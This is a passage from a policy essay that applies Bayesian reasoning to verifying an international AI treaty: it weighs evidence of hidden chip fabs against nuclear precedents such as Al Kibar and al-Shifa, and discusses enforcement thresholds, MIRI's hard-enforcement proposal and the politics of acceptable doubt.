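The rating still affected what Bush did. He told Israel's prime minister that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Israel bombed the reactor on its own in September 2007. Syria then blew up the ruins, buried them and put another building on top. The White House (2008) said the cover-up had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not peaceful. This was probably right, although a government with an undeclared reactor has a reason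 to destroy the evidence whatever the reactor was for.

In 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance without having to settle whether Assad wanted a bomb. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) says the finding rested on the undeclared construction and Syria's failure to provide information.

More of the chain came to light only after Assad fell in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another undeclared site. Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach the hidden uranium. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal as fuel rods. The agency also confirmed that Syria had built a plant to make the fuel, and it linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's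 *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said the reactor's design was very efficient for producing weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". The Institute for Science and International Security said the full scope of the reprocessing project was still unknown, according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026). The IAEA's board nonetheless declared its outstanding questions resolved that September, The Jerusalem Post reported in *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

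The American agencies were right to treat the missing plants as gaps in their knowledge rather than as proof that Syria had no weapons program. The significance of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If a weapons program would have had a reprocessing plant, and the agencies had a 30% chance of finding it, then finding none should have reduced the odds of such a program by 30%. Syria also didn't need the plant immediately, because reactor fuel has to spend months in the reactor and then cool before anyone can reprocess it.

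Suppose investigators find a fab but no data center. If they had a 90% chance of spotting a secret 140-megawatt site, finding none cuts the odds that a program of that size is already running to a tenth of what they were. If they had only a 10% chance of spotting a 1.4-megawatt site, finding none barely changes the odds of a program that small. The state could also build the data center after the fab, since it would not need one until the first finished chips arrived.

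American officials could infer a weapons program without finding the rest of it because the reactor had no other plausible use. An analyst could not make the same inference from an AI chip, which has many plausible uses. If no one can find the data center that was meant to receive the chip, its owner may have planned to sell it.

### When the chips come from an open fab

An investigator could instead start with a data center and trace its chips back, but they might not have come from a hidden fab. TSMC openly made the dies in Huawei's AI processors, apparently believing they were for another customer.

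The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's newer processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of them. Industry sources told the center that about three-quarters of the processors survived packaging, so two million dies would yield roughly 750,000 processors. The hypothetical fab would need more than a year and a half to make that many AI chips.

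A search for secret fabs would have found nothing, because Huawei did not need one for these dies. Huawei was evading American export controls, not an AI treaty, but a covert program could use the same method. To stop it, inspectors would have to monitor the fab's output and also check that the chips ended up with the customer named on the order.

A program could also buy finished chips through an intermediary. American officials suspect something similar happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The investigation began in 2024, according to a statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean officials the next month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Investigators had the seller's records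 and the host government's help, which they would probably lack when tracing chips from a hidden fab.

These other routes make a hidden fab weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose half of cheating states would build one if they had no other source of chips, but only 10% would if they could buy through intermediaries. Suppose also that 5% of honest states would build one in either case. Intermediaries then lower the likelihood ratio for finding a hidden fab from 10 to 2. They also make failing to find one much less reassuring. A perfect search that found no hidden fab would cut the odds of cheating by almost half if cheats had no other source, but by only about 5% if they could use intermediaries.

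## Combining the evidence and deciding what it justifies

By the time governments have to act, an analyst may have several inconclusive findings about a fab. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives an overall probability that the state is cheating, which governments can compare with the confidence each possible response requires. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

### One find of each kind

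Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, which means pursuing nuclear weapons or the option to build them in the nuclear case, and running a covert AI program in the AI case. Suppose also that 50% of cheating states and 1% of honest ones would have an undeclared enrichment plant, while 30% of cheating states and 15% of honest ones would have a hidden fab.

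If 100 of 1,000 states in the same position were cheating, 50 of them and nine of the 900 honest states would have undeclared enrichment plants. Cheats would therefore own 50 of the 59 plants, or 85%. Thirty of the cheating states and 135 of the honest ones would have hidden fabs, so cheats would own only 30 of the 165 fabs, or 18%. The formula gives the same answers. The enrichment plant's likelihood ratio of 50 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 50 to 9, while the fab's ratio of 2 turns them into 2 to 9.

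The ratio of 50 is higher than the 4 to 10 supported by Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on secret plants because it also covers how much likelier a state that wants weapons is to build a plant. Their data compared only countries that had built plants. If a state that wants weapons is five times as likely to build one as a state that doesn't, the combined ratio is between 20 and 50. At 20, the probability of cheating would be 69% instead of 85%.

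The analyst then learns that the fab's owner has an unreported line for packaging AI chips, and that inspectors cannot account for some of the chips the fab should have produced.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting suspicion | | 10% |
| Hidden fab | 2 | 18% |
| Unreported AI packaging line | 3 | 40% |
| Missing chips | 5 | 77% |

Even with all three findings, the analyst has a slightly weaker case than the enrichment plant provided alone.

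### When two findings repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what its finding adds to the earlier findings. The packaging line and the missing chips probably overlap as evidence, because any chips packaged on a line that inspectors don't know about will be missing from the inspectors' accounts, whether the owner wants them for a banned training run or for a search engine.

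Suppose that among states with hidden fabs, chips go missing in 50% of the cheating states and 10% of the honest ones, which gives the ratio of 5 in the table. Among those that also have an unreported packaging line, chips might go missing in 90% of the cheating states and 45% of the honest ones, a ratio of 2. The two findings then have a combined ratio of 3 × 2 = 6 rather than 3 × 5 = 15, and the probability of cheating is 57% rather than 77%.

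An analyst can catch this kind of overlap by asking how surprising each new finding would be if the state were honest, given everything already known about the state. Missing chips are surprising at a fab with no packaging line of its own, but much less so once the analyst has found an unreported packaging line.

### The numbers that matter most

Now suppose that a treaty requires states to declare their fabs, and that this cuts the share of honest states with hidden fabs from 15% to 2%. The ratio for a hidden fab rises from 2 to 15, and finding one is enough by itself to raise the probability of cheating to 63%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the building. If the honest share had stayed at 15%, finding a hidden fab would raise the probability to only 43%, even if every cheating state had one instead of 30% of them.

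The starting suspicion matters about as much as the honest rate:

| Evidence | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared enrichment plant | 34% | 85% | 96% |
| Hidden fab | 2% | 18% | 46% |
| Hidden fab, packaging line and missing chips, allowing for overlap | 11% | 57% | 84% |
| Hidden fab under a declaration rule | 13% | 63% | 87% |

Nobody can measure the starting suspicion, because no state has belonged to an AI treaty of this kind. Some American strategists argue that Beijing favors AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, and an analyst who agreed might start at 30% or higher. A colleague who thought both sides feared superintelligence too much to cheat might start at 1%. Starting from 30% and 1%, they could agree on every finding about the fab and still end up at 84% and 11%.

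The rate for honest states is nearly as uncertain, because the few known cases of hidden chipmaking all come from China. The 30% for cheating states is also a guess, and it may be too high. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known AI models. The MIRI draft would also restrict this kind of research, and a state that secretly did nothing else would have no use for a fab.

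Some of these gaps would narrow after a declaration rule had been in force for several years, because inspectors could count the undeclared fabs that had been discovered and see what they were making. Until then, analysts should probably give a range and explain how they reached it. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which deals with AI-written text in academic publishing, recommends that a report state its starting assumptions, the evidence used and missing, and the resulting probability. It also argues that where violations are rare, a finding of "insufficient evidence" is better than a guess, because most guesses would be wrong and each wrong one would harm someone who had followed the rules.

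### Matching the response to the confidence

A government can make two mistakes. It can act against an honest state, or it can fail to act against a cheating one. If the first mistake is k times as bad as the second, acting makes sense once the probability of cheating exceeds k/(k + 1). The value of k depends on the response, because a wrongly asked question does very little harm and a wrongly dropped bomb does a great deal. With illustrative values:

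| Response | Harm from using it on an honest state, compared with withholding it from a cheating one | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | One fiftieth | 2% |
| Challenge inspection | One ninth | 10% |
| Sanctions | Three times | 75% |
| Force | Twenty times | 95% |

By these standards, a hidden fab alone (18%) would justify questions and an inspection. The fab, packaging line and missing chips together would justify sanctions if the findings were independent (77%), but not if they overlapped (57%). The undeclared enrichment plant would justify sanctions but not an attack.

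An inspection is often worth more than its place in the table suggests, because it changes the probability of cheating. Suppose that probability is 57% when inspectors visit the packaging line. They might account for the missing chips in 80% of honest cases and, because of forged records, in 10% of cheating ones. If they do account for the chips, the probability of cheating falls to 14%. If they don't, it rises to 86%, and governments have a much better case for sanctions than before.

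In practice, governments seem to require far more than 10% confidence before demanding an inspection. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might provoke a similar demand in return. Routine inspections of randomly chosen fabs would partly avoid this problem because they wouldn't imply an accusation.

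Governments could justify some sanctions without proving that a state has a covert AI program. If states had to declare their fabs, governments could be almost certain that a state had failed to report one while being only 63% confident that it had a covert program. They could punish the failure to report, in line with Acton's advice to judge what a state did and not why. But the penalty should then be proportionate to that failure, and governments would still need evidence of an AI program to justify sanctions severe enough to stop one.

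Waiting for more evidence also carries a risk. Baker found that the IAEA's older safeguards system, designed mainly for declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though in each case the weapons program came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough that governments greatly strengthened the system. Governments might get less warning under an AI treaty, because the state could copy a finished model and hide the copies. But discovery at the fab stage comes relatively early. If the fab has only just started on AI wafers, the first finished chips are nearly seven months away, which leaves time for questions and an inspection.

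### Al-Shifa, a factory bombed on thin evidence

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States went straight to force, firing cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials believed that the plant made an ingredient of VX nerve gas and had ties to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden.

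Their only physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent collected near the plant. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical that forms late in one process for making VX. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the CIA could find no explanation for so much EMPTA except VX production. But a spokesperson for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said EMPTA had legitimate commercial uses, according to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*.

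The other evidence concerned the plant's connections. Bin Laden had given money to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which oversaw the country's chemical weapons work, and American analysts believed that al-Shifa belonged to it. In a declassified memo, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, White House officials Clarke and McCarthy (2000) wrote that the analysts had inferred this partly from the soil sample. The two pieces of evidence therefore overlapped, and if the sample was misleading, the link to the corporation also lost much of its support.

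Another apparent confirmation may have repeated the same evidence. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* says White House counterterrorism staff wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan." Senior State Department officials thought they had received a similar verdict independently, but both groups were probably relying on the same report.

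The plant's managers had also been in contact with Iraqis from that country's VX program, and Iraq had planned to make VX using EMPTA. However, al-Shifa had a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary medicines under a UN program, which could explain the contacts. (Clarke and McCarthy add that, according to the UN, the plant never delivered them.)

McCarthy, the senior White House official for intelligence programs, initially warned Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any action. Berger later told the 9/11 Commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. The embassy bombings had just happened, and he understandably feared missing a threat more than making a false accusation.

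Reporters reached the site within hours and found that the plant did make medicines. American officials had not known that its owner was Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman who had bought it earlier that year. According to Benjamin and Simon, the CIA knew about the medicines, but Berger and members of the cabinet did not. Officials then began to describe Idris as a front man for bin Laden. Marshall (1999), in *US evidence of terror links to blitzed medicine factory was `totally wrong'*, pointed out that this claim could not have influenced the decision to attack, because the government had apparently gathered the evidence for it afterward.

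Idris's lawyers hired the investigation firm Kroll, which found no contact between Idris and bin Laden and no facilities at the plant for making nerve-gas ingredients. New soil samples contained neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the compound it breaks down into. The absence of EMPA is stronger evidence than the absence of EMPTA. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported on tests in which less than 2% of the EMPTA added to Sudanese soil could be recovered after five days, while EMPA probably lasts for years. The United States reportedly analyzed the original sample a month after the agent collected it, so finding EMPTA in it means that either the soil had contained a great deal of EMPTA, storage had slowed its breakdown, or something had gone wrong.

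Benjamin gave a partial answer in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that Idris had commissioned the new tests and was suing the United States, and that water from fire hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took the samples. In 2001, an al-Qaeda defector testified that the group had helped Sudan's government work on chemical weapons at another site in Khartoum, a few miles from the plant. Benjamin and Simon thought that both sites were probably involved, but they acknowledged that, given the testimony, the United States might have hit the wrong one.

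The 9/11 Commission reported that Clinton and his senior advisers still defended the decision, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The publicly known evidence was too weak to justify a missile strike. A second soil sample, tested by another laboratory, would have added far more than further inferences from the first.

The government also turned down chances to settle the matter afterwards. Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Clinton to support a UN inspection of the ruins. It later reported that Washington had rejected a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyze its soil sample. The plant's owners sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2005. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America* lists it under political questions, which American judges decline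 to decide.

Nine years later, American officials had much stronger evidence about Al Kibar, yet Bush declined to attack it. The case for attacking a fab would be weaker than for either site. The closest equivalent to the soil sample might be one AI chip that an agent said had come from the fab. The agent could be mistaken or lying, and even if the chip did come from there, it could be one of thousands on their way to a lawful customer.

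The strike also did harm that the simple table leaves out. A false accusation can make it harder to act on a later true one, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the quality of the al-Shifa evidence, along with the failure to kill bin Laden and the partisan politics of the time, probably affected later decisions about using force against him.

### MIRI's case for hard enforcement

MIRI's researchers think the stakes justify much tougher enforcement than governments are now considering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Under the draft agreement, governments would try diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans before resorting to what it calls protective actions.

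A member of MIRI's staff has called the approach "verification at gunpoint". Leaders who feared extinction would demand that a suspect state prove it was not doing dangerous AI work, and would destroy its means of doing that work if it didn't. They would also spend billions of dollars on better monitoring if existing methods left too much doubt. The hope is that a credible threat would deter states from cheating and persuade them to admit inspectors, so that nobody would have to carry it out.

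If this view of the danger is right, the table changes, because failing to stop a real program could kill everyone. Bombing an honest state's fab would no longer look twenty times worse than sparing a cheating state's. It might look far less bad than sparing one, and then even an 18% suspicion could be enough for an attack. But more than four in five of the fabs bombed at that level of suspicion would be innocent, and states that expected such treatment would have good reason to bury their fabs or stay out of the agreement.

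MIRI could reply that even this would be better than extinction. But attacking the wrong fab could itself make extinction more likely, if other states responded by leaving the agreement and racing to build superintelligence. Suppose that bombing a cheating state's fab would lower the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, because the state might have other chips, while bombing an honest state's fab would raise it by two points. An attack would then reduce the risk only if governments were more than 67% sure that the state was cheating. If the two figures were swapped, governments would still need to be more than 33% sure. High stakes alone therefore don't justify acting on weak evidence, because the certainty needed also depends on how much each possible mistake would add to the risk of catastrophe.

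Who owns the fab also matters, because China and the United States are probably the countries most able to build one in secret, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. The draft's requirement of credible evidence is a safeguard, but if only some leaders came to share MIRI's view of the danger, they might see a strike as self-defense while the rest saw it as aggression.

MIRI's argument is stronger as a case for compelling access, since an honest state subjected to an unnecessary inspection loses only some secrets and some production time. A government could threaten severe sanctions against a state that refused all access, including managed access, without claiming to know what was inside the fab.

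### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Governments would still disagree about how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this is a political choice that cannot be settled by better sensors. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification.

His main example comes from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed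 later that year did not ban underground tests.

Technical evidence still limited what each side could reasonably claim. Gallagher's history describes the dispute over a real method of cheating, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and said any chance of it was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and leave no other trace. The science did not determine how much risk a government should take.

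Other treaties support the same conclusion. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. It also found that when a treaty's verification is unusually strict or weak for the danger involved, politics at the time of the negotiations explains the difference better than the weapons do.

Daley thinks AI could make the problem worse. A government that doubts a rival asks for more access. The rival fears spying, partly because AI can extract secrets from innocent-looking data, so it restricts what inspectors see. That leaves more doubt, which opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting it takes still more access. He writes about data centers, but the same could happen at a fab.

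He suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. They should also jointly test possible methods of cheating, have the results independently replicated, and publish the ranges of uncertainty. That would make it harder for someone to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement was close.

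For fabs, the parties could decide beforehand that an unexplained HBM purchase triggers questions and an unreported packaging line triggers an inspection. This would help because governments would choose their standards before they knew whose fab was under suspicion. But the parties could still disagree about how to count the evidence. In the worked example, the probability of cheating is 77% if the packaging line and the missing chips are separate findings and 57% if they overlap, and the threshold for sanctions is 75%. The accuser would say the findings were separate, the accused state would say they were the same finding reported twice, and each could probably find engineers who agreed.
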